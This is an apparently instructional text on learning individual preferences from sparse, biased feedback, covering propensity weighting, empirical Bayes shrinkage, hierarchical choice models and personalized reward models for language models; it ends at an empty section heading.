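Statisticians call ratings missing at random if the chance that a person leaves an item unrated doesn't depend on the rating she would have given. Recommender data often violate this condition, because people mostly watch and rate what they expect to like. Others rate only when they feel strongly, which leaves the middle of the scale underrepresented.

Marlin and Zemel gathered evidence on this question from Yahoo's music service. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) reports that 15,400 users gave more than 300,000 ratings to songs they chose themselves, and 5,400 of those users also rated ten songs picked at random. The ratings of randomly picked songs show what people think of music they didn't select.

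In a simulation with films, Schnabel and colleagues used the rating distribution that Marlin and Zemel reported. They made users 64 times as likely to rate a film they would give a 4 or 5 as one they would give a 1. With this setting, the simulated ratings had roughly the same distribution as those in a real film dataset. Ratings of 1 made up 6% of the observed ratings, which implies that they would have made up more than half if users had rated every film.

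A system that ignores missing ratings can rank a worse model above a better one. In the same simulation, one set of predictions gave five stars to some one-star films, and another gave five stars to the same number of four-star films. Their true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026, respectively. Measured on the observed ratings alone, the errors were 0.011 and 0.173, so the much worse predictions appeared better.

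Skipped comparisons can also make a person's preferences look stronger than they are. Suppose Ana votes only when one answer seems clearly better. She perceives the difference between the two answers' rewards with a logistic error, and skips the pair if the perceived difference is smaller than 1 in either direction. If the true difference is 0.5, she would pick the better answer 62% of the time if she voted on every pair. Among the pairs she doesn't skip, she picks it 67% of the time, because skipping removes close calls, where she would more often choose the worse answer. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to her votes then estimates the difference at 0.73 instead of 0.5.

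Asking people directly doesn't always avoid selection bias. *A First Look at Selection Bias in Preference Elicitation for Recommendation* (2024) found it in partly simulated data for a system that asks people about only 35 topics. A recommender's earlier choices also affect the feedback it records. *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Sinha, Gleich and Ramani, 2017) models the observed ratings as people's true ratings plus a contribution from the recommender.

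### Inverse propensity weighting

Survey statisticians correct for groups that rarely respond by giving more weight to those who do. Schnabel and colleagues apply the same idea to ratings. The propensity P of an item is the probability that the person rates it, and the estimated average error of a model over N items is

(1/N) × Σ error / P

where the sum covers only the rated items. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) sets out why this works: an item enters the sum with probability P and counts 1/P when it does, so the propensities cancel and its expected contribution is just its error.

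Suppose an assistant gives Ana 100 answers, of which she likes 50. She rates 40% of the answers she likes and 10% of those she dislikes, so on average the system receives 20 positive ratings and 5 negative ones. The raw approval rate is 80%. Weighting each positive rating by 1/0.4 = 2.5 and each negative one by 1/0.1 = 10 gives totals of 50 and 50, which recovers the true rate of 50%.

Weighting the ratings increases the variance of the estimate. Each negative rating stands for ten answers, and the number of negative ratings varies by about two from one sample to another, so the estimated number of disliked answers is typically off by about 21. With only ten answers, half of them disliked, there is a 59% chance that Ana rates none of the disliked ones. In that case, weighting can't make up for the missing ratings, and the system infers that she likes everything.

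A common remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of items. If Ana gives eight negative ratings instead of five, the original method estimates that she liked 50 of the 100 answers and disliked 80, which is impossible. Dividing by the sum of the weights, 130, gives a dislike rate of 62%. This version is slightly biased but often has lower variance. Schnabel and colleagues also note that it may help to overestimate very small propensities on purpose, because this limits the largest weights.

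Weighting reduced a standard recommender's mean squared error on two real datasets in which people had also rated randomly chosen items. The error fell from 1.89 to 0.99 on the Yahoo music data, and from 1.20 to 1.09 on data from 290 people shopping for a coat in a mock online store. In the film simulations, the weighted estimates were never less accurate than the unweighted ones, even when the propensities were badly estimated.

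This is encouraging for a service with many users, but those simulations drew nearly 80,000 ratings at a time. The Yahoo propensities also depended only on the rating, with the same values for every user and song, and estimating them required some of the random ratings. Shared propensities can make the estimate worse for an unusual person. Suppose Ana dislikes half the answers she gets, and rates 40% of those she dislikes but only 10% of those she likes. Judging by her raw ratings, she dislikes 80% of answers. If the system applies the weights that suit most people, that estimate rises to 94%.

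Weighting also relies on the ratings being comparable. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the field, points out that research on selection bias usually assumes a person rates a given item the same way in the training data as in the setting where the system will operate. That assumption fails if Ana answers an unexpected request for a rating carelessly.

### Impulse and reflection

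All these corrections treat behaviour as a noisy or incomplete record of what a person wants. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that behaviour can also reflect something other than what the person wants. In their example, a party guest finishes a bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, while the guest hopes the host will take the bowl away.

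Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as having an impulsive self and a reflective self, and they take the reflective self's preferences to be the person's actual ones. The reflective self decides whether to visit the platform. After each post or video, the impulsive self may continue to the next one automatically. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay.

In an example of the model's simplest version, each item is worth 1.2 to the user's reflective self while she still wants more, and the time it takes is worth 1. She wants ten items on average, so her average net gain would be 2 if she stopped there. Further items are worth nothing to her, but after each item she views another on impulse with probability p. This adds p / (1 − p) unwanted items on average, each taking time worth 1. With p = 0.5, she views an average of 11 items per visit and gains an average of 1.

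Two changes could lengthen her visits to 11.5 items. Better content might lead her to want 10.5 items instead of 10, which raises her gain to 1.1. More compulsive content might raise p to 0.6, which cuts her gain to 0.5. A platform that measures only the length of visits can't tell these changes apart. If it keeps raising p, her visits get longer until p passes two thirds, when a visit is no longer worthwhile and she stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users of a platform suddenly delete their accounts.

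The platform in the model is trying to make its users happy, so the argument doesn't depend on greed. It also applies to explicit choices. Ana may take a few seconds to pick the more entertaining of two answers and later wish she had picked the one that got her tax form right. Her comparison shows what she preferred when she clicked, and the system would have to ask her again later to find out whether she still agrees.

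Behaviour is still worth using, because many people never rate anything and there may be no other evidence of what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues don't want platforms to ignore it, since a host can safely refill an empty salad bowl and not everything that appeals to impulse is bad for people. They propose using small amounts of additional data to learn which content is more like crisps than salad. Some people can't stop eating nuts and others can, so a personal model has to learn both what Ana tends to do and which of her habits she would endorse. Her stated wishes can also mislead, since she may ask for detailed explanations that she never reads.

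### Signals in conversations with assistants

Developers of assistants face the same questions when their reward models learn from more than comparisons, as the reward models in UXBench Pro do. Training on likes and similar reactions can teach a system to please people without helping them, and these signals are also ambiguous.

| What Ana does | As evidence of preference | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
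| Copies part of an answer | She found it useful | She is pasting it elsewhere to check it |
| Asks for a new answer | She disliked the first one | She wants several options for a birthday message |
| Asks a follow-up question | The answer interested her | The answer was unclear |
| Leaves without replying | She lost patience | She got what she needed |
| Comes back the next day | She was satisfied | The first solution didn't work |

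Repeated reactions to the same item can help show what a person's feedback means. Deezer's *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025) deals with a music service where most feedback comes from listening and skipping, and a skip usually means leaving a song within 30 seconds. People play the same songs many times, so the service can compare a listener's reactions across plays. One skip might mean that the listener was in the wrong mood, but if she skips a song on every play, she probably dislikes it.

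An assistant seldom gives the same answer twice, so it would have to look for repeated reactions to features that its answers share. If Ana cuts the opening paragraph from six of the eight letters it drafts for her, that is fairly good evidence of how she feels about opening paragraphs, though a single cut would not be.

The system can also check what her behaviour means by asking her. If it asked her to rate one answer in ten, chosen at random, it could estimate how often she copies answers she likes and how often she copies those she doesn't. Because the system chooses the answers, the ratings wouldn't depend on which ones she feels like rating, provided she responds to most of the requests. Someone who receives 200 answers a month would get 20 requests a month, which equals the total number of comparisons Ana has made so far.

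## How does a prior learned from other people reduce the error?

A system can use other people's feedback to replace a generic prior with one based on evidence. The feedback shows what people typically want and how much they differ, and the system needs to know both to decide how far to trust Ana's few answers.

### Ana's ratings and the average person's

The calculation is simplest with numerical ratings. Suppose Ana rates n concise answers. Her ratings scatter around her true opinion of such answers with variance s², and people's true opinions vary around a population mean m with variance t². Let y be the average of her ratings. An estimate that combines the two sources starts at m and moves a fraction w of the way towards y:

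estimate = m + w(y − m)

The noise in y has variance s²/n, and a fraction w of that noise reaches the estimate. The estimate also misses a fraction 1 − w of Ana's true distance from the mean. Averaged over people, the expected squared error is therefore

w² × s²/n + (1 − w)² × t²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w = t² / (t² + s²/n)

At this weight, the error is w × s²/n. If opinions and noise are both normally distributed, the estimate is also the mean of Ana's posterior.

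If t = 1, s = 3 and Ana has given nine ratings, then s²/n is 1, the weight on her average is 0.5 and the expected squared error is 0.5. Her average and the population mean would each have an expected squared error of 1 if used alone, so combining them cuts the error in half. With 36 ratings, the weight rises to 0.8 and the prior makes little difference.

| Ratings from Ana | Weight on her own average | Error of her average alone | Error of the population mean alone | Error of the combination |
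|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 9.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 144 | 0.94 | 0.063 | 1.00 | 0.059 |

The weight also equals n / (n + s²/t²). Here s²/t² is 9, so the prior counts for as much as nine of Ana's ratings. If people differed more, with t = 3, the prior would count for only one rating, and after nine ratings it would reduce the error only from 1 to 0.9. A learned prior therefore helps least when people differ a lot, which is also when they would benefit most from a personal model.

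### James, Stein and the baseball players

In practice nobody knows m or t². James and Stein published an estimator in 1961 that takes the weight from the data. In the version that shrinks towards the group's own mean, each of N people has an average y_i with the same noise variance v, and

w = 1 − (N − 3) × v / Σ (y_i − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the mean of all the averages. Across people, the averages vary with variance t² + v. If the sum is barely larger than noise alone would make it, the weight is close to zero and everyone's estimate moves almost to the group mean.

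The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* presents the theorem that made this method famous. With at least four people, the method has a lower expected total squared error than estimating each person's value by their own average, whatever the true values are. The proof requires normal noise of known variance, but it doesn't assume that the true values come from a common distribution. The result surprised statisticians, who had used the plain averages for more than a century.

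Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, used the method to predict the batting averages of 18 major-league baseball players for the rest of the 1970 season from each player's average after his first 45 official at-bats. On a scale where luck alone would give the 18 early averages a variance of 1, their variance was about 1.12. Most of the differences between players could therefore have been luck, and the estimated weight on a player's own average was only 0.21.

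| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunken estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Swoboda | .244 | .259 | .230 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |

Shrinkage reduced the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 and gave a closer prediction for 15 of the 18 players. Clemente was one of the three exceptions. Efron and Morris had included him because he was an unusually good hitter, to test the method on a case that should not suit it.

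The theorem covers only the total error, so shrinkage can make a particular person's estimate worse. In the earlier example with nine ratings, the estimate for someone whose true opinion is d away from the mean has an expected squared error of 0.25 + 0.25d². This exceeds 1, the error of the person's own average, when d is greater than 1.73, as it is for about 8% of people if opinions follow a bell curve. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* reports a simulation with ten true values, one of them far from the rest. Shrinkage lowered the total error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved nine of the estimates, but it nearly doubled the error for the outlier, from 1.08 to 2.04. According to Efron and Morris, the expected error for one member of a group of k can be as much as k/4 times what it would be without shrinkage.

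They also describe a compromise that limits how far shrinkage can move any estimate from the person's own average. One version keeps 80% of the expected reduction in error for the group of 18 and lowers the worst expected error for an individual from 4.60 to 1.52, where 1 is the error without shrinkage.

People also differ in how much feedback they give. Efron and Morris handle such differences by giving each case its own noise variance, and they illustrate this with rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest raw rate had 29% more cases than expected, but its sample was so small that the standard error was 30 percentage points. Shrinkage cut its estimate to 3.5% above expectation. The next city was 21% above expectation with a standard error of 4 points, so its estimate fell only to 19% and it moved into first place. Similarly, three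 enthusiastic reactions from a newcomer may be weaker evidence of a strong taste than thirty mildly positive ones from a regular user.

### From ratings to choices

Ana's comparisons give feature weights to shrink rather than an average. Marketing researchers faced the same problem with shoppers. Rossi and Allenby, in *Bayesian Statistics and Marketing*, note that household purchase records rarely contain more than 20 observations per household in a product category. Many shoppers never buy some of the brands, so maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate of their preferences, and the prior largely determines what can be inferred about them.

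The standard solution is the hierarchical multinomial logit. Each option has a feature vector x, each person has a coefficient vector β, and

P(person chooses option i) = exp(x_i·β) / Σ_j exp(x_j·β)

With two options this is the Bradley-Terry model with a reward of x·β. The hierarchical part is a population distribution for the coefficients,

β ~ N(m, S)

where m is now a vector of population means and S is a covariance matrix. The diagonal of S holds the variance of each coefficient across people, and the other entries show which coefficients tend to be high or low together. The model estimates m and S from everyone's choices. The amount of shrinkage therefore adapts to the population: if people turn out to be alike, S is small and the model pulls each person strongly towards m.

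*Hierarchical Bayes Models* (Allenby, Rossi and McCulloch, 2005) applies this to a telephone survey about credit cards. A regional bank asked 946 customers to choose between pairs of cards that differed in only two features, such as the annual fee and the interest rate. Each customer answered 13 to 17 questions, but none saw comparisons involving every feature, so no customer's own answers could determine all 14 of the model's coefficients. On average, customers strongly disliked a card from an out-of-state bank (a coefficient of −3.61), but a low fixed interest rate (4.78) or a low annual fee (3.97) outweighed this.

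### What the covariance adds

With this prior, a person's most probable coefficients satisfy

β = m + S × Σ (1 − p) z

where the sum runs over the person's comparisons, z is the features of the chosen option minus those of the rejected one, and p is the probability that the fitted coefficients give to the choice. A choice that the coefficients predict well has p close to 1 and adds little. Multiplying by S spreads the effect of each choice to every coefficient that varies together with the features in that comparison.

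In the credit-card survey, liking a low annual fee and tolerating an out-of-state bank had a covariance of 8.5, or a correlation of about 0.63 given the variances Allenby and colleagues report. Suppose a customer with average demographics picks a card with a low fee and a high interest rate over one with a high fee and a low rate. Putting the survey's estimates into the formula raises the coefficient for a low fee from 3.97 to 5.62 and lowers the one for a low interest rate from 4.78 to 3.97. It also moves the out-of-state coefficient from −3.61 to −2.55, although neither card's description mentioned the bank. The out-of-state coefficient would not have changed if S had zeros off the diagonal.

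The covariance also matters for decisions about a group. An out-of-state card with a low interest rate appeals more on average than one with a low fee. But people who care about fees also tend to mind the bank's location less, so more customers feel strongly positive about the low-fee card. Allenby and colleagues estimate that 7.5% of the preference distribution for the low-fee card lies above a high threshold, compared with 4.5% for the low-interest card.

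A learned covariance also changes how a model divides credit among confounded features. When Ana's short answers were also plainer and more accurate, the generic prior split her preference evenly among the three features. Suppose instead that the variances in S are 4 for people's taste for brevity, 1 for their taste for plain language and 0.25 for how much they value accuracy, with no correlations. The model would then attribute 76% of Ana's departure from the average to brevity, which is still a guess about her, but one based on evidence of how people differ.

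Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, measured these effects on the credit-card data. They fitted the hierarchical model to 846 customers and tested it on the other 100. Before seeing any of a new customer's choices, the model predicted 74.1% of them correctly, compared with 51.0% for a prior centred on zero. They also took a prior whose mean came from a language model and compared a generic covariance, with equal variances and no correlations, with the covariance learned from customers. Before any choices, accuracy was 62.7% with the generic covariance and 63.7% with the learned one. After eleven choices, it was 70.9% with the generic covariance and 77.5% with the learned one, close to the full hierarchical model's 77.9%. The mean therefore determined how good the first predictions were, while the covariance affected how quickly the model learned from choices. The learned covariance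 sped up learning on six of the seven datasets they tried.

Even one observation of a person can be valuable when a population model helps to interpret it. *The Value of Purchase History Data in Target Marketing* found that tailoring grocery coupons to a household's short purchase history produced 2.5 times the net revenue gain of sending everyone the same coupon. Using a single observed purchase produced a gain 50% larger than sending everyone the same coupon.

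### Fitting everyone at once

Estimating m and S requires everyone's coefficients, and estimating each person's coefficients requires m and S. The usual way out is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that draws random samples from the posterior instead of calculating it directly. Starting from arbitrary values, the procedure that Allenby and colleagues describe repeats three steps:

1. For each person, draw plausible coefficients given that person's choices and the current m and S.
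2. Draw a plausible m given everyone's current coefficients and S.
3. Draw a plausible S given the same coefficients and the new m.

The second and third steps don't use the choices, because the coefficients already contain all the information the choices provide about the population. In the credit-card study, the draws stabilized after about 6,000 of the 20,000 rounds. The average of a person's later draws is an estimate of that person's coefficients, and the spread of those draws measures the uncertainty.

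That uncertainty is often large. For one randomly selected customer, the draws for a low annual fee and a high rebate were centred near zero and spread widely on both sides. Allenby and colleagues warn that using only the averages leads to overconfident predictions, and recommend predicting from every draw and combining the results. For Ana, the system would calculate the probability of her next choice under each sampled set of weights and average those probabilities.

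### Choosing actions with a shared prior

An assistant also has to choose what to show people while it is still learning about them. A bandit problem is a simple model of this, in which the system picks one action at each step and observes only that action's reward. *Hierarchical Bayesian Bandits* (Hong, Kveton and colleagues, 2022) adds the population structure to this model. Each user has a weight vector drawn from a normal distribution around a shared mean, and both the weights and the mean are unknown to the system.

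The algorithm extends Thompson sampling, which acts on a random draw from the posterior. It first draws a plausible population mean based on everyone's history. It then draws plausible weights for Ana, given that mean and her own history, and takes the action that would be best if those weights were correct. While her weights are still uncertain, the draws vary and the algorithm tries different actions. As her history grows, the draws converge on her actual weights.

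Hong and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best action for each user. For J users with n interactions each, and ignoring logarithms and smaller terms, their upper bound on expected regret is proportional to

J √(c₁n) + √(c₂Jn)

The first term is the loss from learning about the individuals, and c₁ grows with how much users differ. The second is the loss from learning the shared mean, and c₂ grows with the initial uncertainty about that mean. Dividing by J gives a loss per user of √(c₁n) + √(c₂n/J). With 100 users, the loss per user from learning the mean is a tenth of what it would be with one user, while the loss from learning about each individual stays the same.

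A system that treats every user separately has no second term, but its c₁ is larger because it covers uncertainty about the mean as well as differences between users. In one of Hong and colleagues' simulations, users' weights had a standard deviation of 0.1 around the shared mean, and the mean itself had a prior standard deviation of 1. Without sharing, the system therefore starts each user with a prior about ten times as wide as the spread between users. With ten users and 200 interactions each, sharing lowered regret, though the algorithm did worse than one that knew the true mean from the start. The researchers made the users very similar so that the benefit would be easy to measure.

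The bound describes an average over users, so an unusual user may lose more. It also assumes that the system knows how much users vary. Hong and colleagues have no matching lower bound to show that regret must be this large, and they say that sharing improves only the constants, not how regret grows with n.

### When the population is small

Most of the examples so far have had enough people to estimate the population distribution accurately. When estimating the population mean, the number of people matters more than the amount of data from each. Hong and colleagues point out that each person's average acts as a single noisy observation of that mean. In the notation of the rating example, its variance is t² + s²/n, which never falls below t² however many ratings the person gives.

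With t = 1 and s = 3, 90 ratings from each of ten people give an estimate of m with a variance of 0.11. Nine ratings from each of 100 people, also 900 in total, reduce the variance to 0.02. Single ratings from 900 people would reduce it further, to 0.011, but they would not show how much people differ, because real differences can't be separated from noise with only one rating per person.

Not knowing t² raises the error surprisingly little. When the noise variance of each average equals t², as it does with nine ratings, *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* shows that estimating the weight from ten people raises the average error by 20%, from 0.5 to 0.6 in the example. Estimating m from the same ten people as well raises it to 0.65, still well below the error of 1 without shrinkage. With a hundred people, estimating both gives an error of 0.515.

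Moderate mistakes in the prior are also tolerable. If the system assumes that t is 0.5 or 2 when it is really 1, the error after nine ratings is 0.68 either way. A badly wrong mean does more damage. If m is off by more than about 1.4, the combined estimate is worse on average than one based only on Ana's ratings, even with the correct t.

Error in the estimated prior affects measures of uncertainty more than the estimates themselves. The simple way to calculate an interval treats the estimated prior as exact, which makes the interval too narrow, especially for people far from the mean. The chapter gives a correction that also covers the uncertainty in the estimated weight. It makes Clemente's interval almost 1.6 times as wide when the 17 other players serve as the population. A fully Bayesian model avoids the problem by drawing new values of m and S in every round, so that uncertainty about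 the population carries over to each person's estimate.

Choice models with many coefficients need data from more people. A covariance matrix for 14 coefficients has 105 distinct entries, too many to estimate from a handful of customers. With so few people, the results depend more on the priors for m and S, which Rossi and Allenby say analysts often make very vague because data from many people would normally outweigh them.

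Arcanjo and colleagues fitted the hierarchical model to random samples of users and treated the resulting estimates of m and S as exact. With only a few users, the priors were badly overconfident. On a dataset of Chinese car buyers, priors fitted to fewer than about six users gave worse probability forecasts for new users than a prior centred on zero. Some fits failed completely, for instance when nobody in a sample of London travellers had used one of the means of transport.

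To describe how people differ, a reward model with 4,096 input activations would need a covariance matrix with about 8.4 million distinct entries. That is far more than any existing preference dataset could determine, so reward models for language models need a more compact description.

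## How do reward models for language models share information between users?

Most personal reward models for language models assume that people differ in only a few ways, and use everyone's choices to learn what those ways are. The usual form is

r(x, y, u) = w_u · φ(x, y)

Here φ turns a response into k numbers, and w_u is a list of k weights for person u. Each number is the output of a separate reward function, called a basis reward. The developer learns the basis rewards from all users' comparisons rather than choosing them by hand, so one may come to track formality and another length. The developer then needs Ana's twenty choices only to determine her k weights.

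### Counting parameters

Suppose a language model produces d = 4,096 activations for each response, and φ computes k = 5 basis rewards as weighted sums of them. Then φ has dk = 20,480 parameters regardless of how many people use the system, and each person adds five more. A separate model for each person would have 4,096 parameters. The table assumes that everyone gives twenty comparisons.

| People | Comparisons in total | Parameters, separate models | Parameters, shared basis rewards |
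|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 40,960 | 20,530 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 4,096,000 | 25,480 |
| 100,000 | 2,000,000 | 409,600,000 | 520,480 |

Separate models have about 205 parameters for every comparison, no matter how many people take part, whereas shared basis rewards with 100,000 people give almost four comparisons for every parameter. With shared basis rewards, a good fit to one person's choices is also stronger evidence of that person's preferences, because five weights can rarely reproduce twenty random choices.

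The restriction to k basis rewards is itself a prior. Ana's implied weights on the 4,096 activations must be a mixture of five fixed patterns, so the model can't represent any other taste. If no basis reward responds to humour, the model won't learn that she likes jokes, even if she picks the funnier answer a hundred times.

Park and colleagues worked out how much this sharing helps. Let N people give n comparisons each. They bound how far a policy trained on someone's learned reward falls short of the best policy under that person's true reward. When φ consists of weighted sums, and leaving out constants, logarithms and minor terms, their bound on the square of the shortfall is proportional to

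k(dk + Nk) / (Nn) + k/n

The complexity term dk + Nk is the parameter count from the last column of the table. For separate models the term is Nd, and dividing it by Nn leaves d/n, which does not shrink as more people join. With sharing, the expression multiplies out to dk²/(Nn) + k²/n + k/n. The part containing d comes from learning the basis rewards, and it falls as N grows. The rest comes from learning one person's weights, and it falls only if that person gives more feedback. Park and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can reduce the shortfall below a multiple of √(k/n). Other people's data can therefore reduce how much feedback Ana has to give, but she still has to give some.

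Almost the same bound holds for a new user whose choices were not used to learn φ. The bound assumes that everyone's true reward has the factorised form and that the people in the data differ in all k directions. If they all felt the same way about formality, the model could not learn from their choices how to represent someone who feels differently.

### Weights that sum to one

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) took the factorised form from recommender systems, which use it to fill in a table of people and items from a few entries per person. For a language model, every possible response to every possible prompt would need its own column, so LoRe replaces the columns with a function that can score any response. In the experiments, this function was a linear layer on top of the 4,096 activations of an existing reward model.

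LoRe first fits the basis rewards and the weights of all existing users together, by maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model. It averages the loss over each person's comparisons before summing across people, so someone with many comparisons counts no more than anyone else. For a new user, it freezes the basis rewards and fits only that person's weights.

LoRe's weights must be non-negative and sum to one, which acts as the prior. Suppose one basis reward favours short answers by 2 and another favours long answers by 1. If Ana's weight on the first is w, her reward for a short answer exceeds her reward for a long one by 2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1. If she picks the short answer in seven of ten pairs, the best-fitting w is 0.62, which reproduces the 70% rate. If she picks it all ten times, w stops at 1, and the predicted chance that she picks the short answer again is 0.88, whereas without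 the constraint that chance would be 1.

The constraint also shares information about preferences that all the basis rewards have in common. If every basis reward favours the more accurate of two answers, any weighted average of them does too, so the model predicts that Ana will favour it before she has made any choices. But the constraint doesn't pull her estimate towards the average person where the basis rewards disagree. After Ana chooses the shorter answer once, the best-fitting w is 1, the same as after ten such choices. A hierarchical model would have moved much less from the average after one choice.

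Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on 643 new users from PRISM with fewer than four examples each. It predicted 71.0% of their held-out choices, compared with 61.0% for a shared reward model. That lead is uncertain, since Cai and colleagues later measured 63.1% for LoRe and 64.2% for a shared model on the same dataset.

### Weights held near zero

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduces PReF, which lets the weights take any value, including negative ones, and penalises their squares. As with the ridge penalty on a separate model, this amounts to a Gaussian prior centred on zero, but over only a handful of weights. A person who has given no feedback gets weights of zero, so the model predicts 50:50 for every pair. The penalty therefore pulls predictions towards no preference rather than towards the average preference.

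When φ and the weights are fitted together, the data alone can't determine the size of either, because multiplying every basis reward by ten and dividing every weight by ten leaves all predictions unchanged. Penalising the weights also removes this freedom.

The joint fit has many local optima, so its result depends on where it starts. PReF computes the initial weights and basis rewards from a table with a row for each person, a column for each pair of responses and the person's choice in each cell. It does this with singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a table by a few underlying patterns. Results varied much more from run to run when the fit started from random values instead.

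This requires many people to judge the same pairs, which rarely happens. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so their comparisons don't overlap. Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to simulate users and add judgements until each prompt had fifty.

Once φ is fixed, finding a newcomer's weights is an ordinary logistic regression, and PReF chooses the questions that will teach it most. Let z be the difference in basis rewards between two candidate responses. The system looks for the pair with the largest value of

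zᵀ H⁻¹ z, where H = Σ p(1 − p) z zᵀ + βI

The sum runs over the questions the person has already answered, p is the predicted chance of the choice in each, β is the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. H measures how precisely the weights are known in each direction. Suppose Ana has answered ten questions in which only length differed, by 1 each time, and p was about 0.5 each time. With β = 1, H is 10 × 0.25 + 1 = 3.5 for length and still 1 for formality. The standard error is then about 0.53 for her weight on length and 1 for her weight on formality. The next question should therefore compare a formal answer with an informal one of the same length, and PReF generates such a pair. In simulations, fifteen questions chosen this way were as informative as more than forty random ones.

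More basis rewards can describe people better but leave more weights to estimate. With forty answers per person, accuracy hardly improved beyond six basis rewards. GPT-4 labeled the basis rewards that PReF had learned from simulated users, and its labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness".

They also tested these basis rewards on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer made fifteen choices from which the system estimated their weights, then fifteen more between GPT-4o's default answer and a version adapted to those weights. Volunteers chose the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%), which is encouraging given that the basis rewards were learned entirely from simulated people. However, the study didn't test answers adapted to someone else's weights, so some of this preference may reflect changes that most people would have liked.

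In a separate simulation based on PRISM, answers written to follow participants' own instructions beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time. PReF's answers beat unpersonalised ones 76.7% of the time after five choices, but language models judged the answers.

### A code inferred from the choices

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces variational preference learning. This method trains a second neural network, the encoder, to turn a person's comparisons into a list of numbers, or code, that summarises their taste. The reward model takes this code as an extra input alongside the response, so the method doesn't fit weights to a new person. The code replaces w_u, and the reward no longer has to be a weighted sum.

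The word "variational" refers to a standard way of training such models. The encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each number in the code, and the reward model receives a random draw from that distribution. Training then maximises

average log-probability of the person's choices − KL(code distribution ‖ prior)

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The prior is typically a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This term serves the same purpose as the penalty on weights in PReF.

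Suppose the code is a single number, and the encoder considers a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 for Ana. The divergence from the prior is

½ (2² + 0.5² − 1 − ln 0.5²) = 2.32

If this code raises the predicted chance of each of her choices from 0.50 to 0.84, each choice adds 0.52 to the log-probability. Four such choices add 2.08, which is less than the penalty for moving away from the prior, while five add 2.59, which is more. The encoder therefore learns to stay near the prior for people with little feedback and to move away as consistent evidence builds up. Bose and colleagues explain that the noise from the random draws also helps the reward model learn sensible rewards across the whole range of codes, not just at the codes of people in the training data.

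Adapting to a new user takes one pass through the encoder and no optimisation, but the system can only use feedback in the ways the encoder learned during training. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated users. Variational preference learning scored 78% after five answers and 80% after both ten and twenty, while PReF rose from 77% to 83% and then 85%. Bose and colleagues also saw little improvement in variational preference learning as they added examples, but Cai and colleagues found that it improved steadily, so the plateau may depend on the dataset or the implementation.

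### A learned starting point

Meta Reward Modeling, the method of Cai and colleagues, returns to weighted basis rewards and needs only two of them. It learns a set of starting weights w₀ from which a small adjustment suits most people. One round of training works as follows:

1. Take a few people and set each one's weights to w₀.
2. Adjust each person's weights by one step on a tenth of that person's comparisons.
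3. Measure how well the adjusted weights predict the other nine tenths.
4. Change w₀ and the basis rewards so that these predictions would have been better.

The procedure thus rehearses during training what it will have to do for a newcomer, which is to predict many choices from a few. In its basic form, the step that adjusts the weights is

w = w₀ + α Σ (1 − p) z

where z is the chosen answer's basis rewards minus the rejected answer's, p is the chance that w₀ gave to the choice, and α is the step size. Suppose w₀ is (1, 0.5) and Ana picks an answer with z = (−1, 2). The starting weights give her choice a score difference of 0 and a probability of 0.50. With α = 0.5, the step adds 0.5 × 0.5 × (−1, 2), which changes her weights to (0.75, 1) and raises the probability of that choice to 0.78.

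This is close to the formula for a person's most probable coefficients in a hierarchical model, β = m + S Σ (1 − p) z, with the starting weights w₀ replacing the population mean m and the step size replacing the covariance S. The starting point and the limit of one step therefore act as the prior. Unlike PReF's penalty, this prior keeps each person's weights near a typical taste. The update is cruder than the hierarchical formula, though, because it uses a single step size for every direction instead of a full covariance, and it computes p from the starting weights instead of the final ones.

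Averaging over people would favour starting weights that suit the majority. Cai and colleagues counter this by giving more weight to people whose choices the model still predicts badly after adapting. They multiply each person's loss L on the held-back comparisons by σ((L − τ) / 0.5), where τ is the median loss in the group. A loss 0.5 above the median gets a weight of 0.73, 2.7 times the 0.27 given to a loss 0.5 below it. They also tried keeping only the hardest cases, but this made training less stable.

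On PRISM, the method predicted 65.2% of newcomers' choices, compared with 64.2% for a shared model. On Reddit TLDR, the figures were 69.6% and 67.8%. An earlier version of the method scored 64.9% on PRISM newcomers. Removing the learned starting point lowered that score to 63.1%, while removing the extra weight on hard users lowered it to 64.5%.

The extra weight raised accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth of newcomers, the people it was meant to help, only from 37.2% to 37.9%. Both figures are below the 50% that guessing would give, partly because the test sets were small. If the model's true accuracy were 65% for everyone and each person had eleven test choices, the unluckiest tenth would still score about 40%. A person may therefore look hard to predict because a few of their choices happened to go against the model, and the extra weight can't distinguish this bad luck from unusual taste.

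### Similar users and uncertain weights

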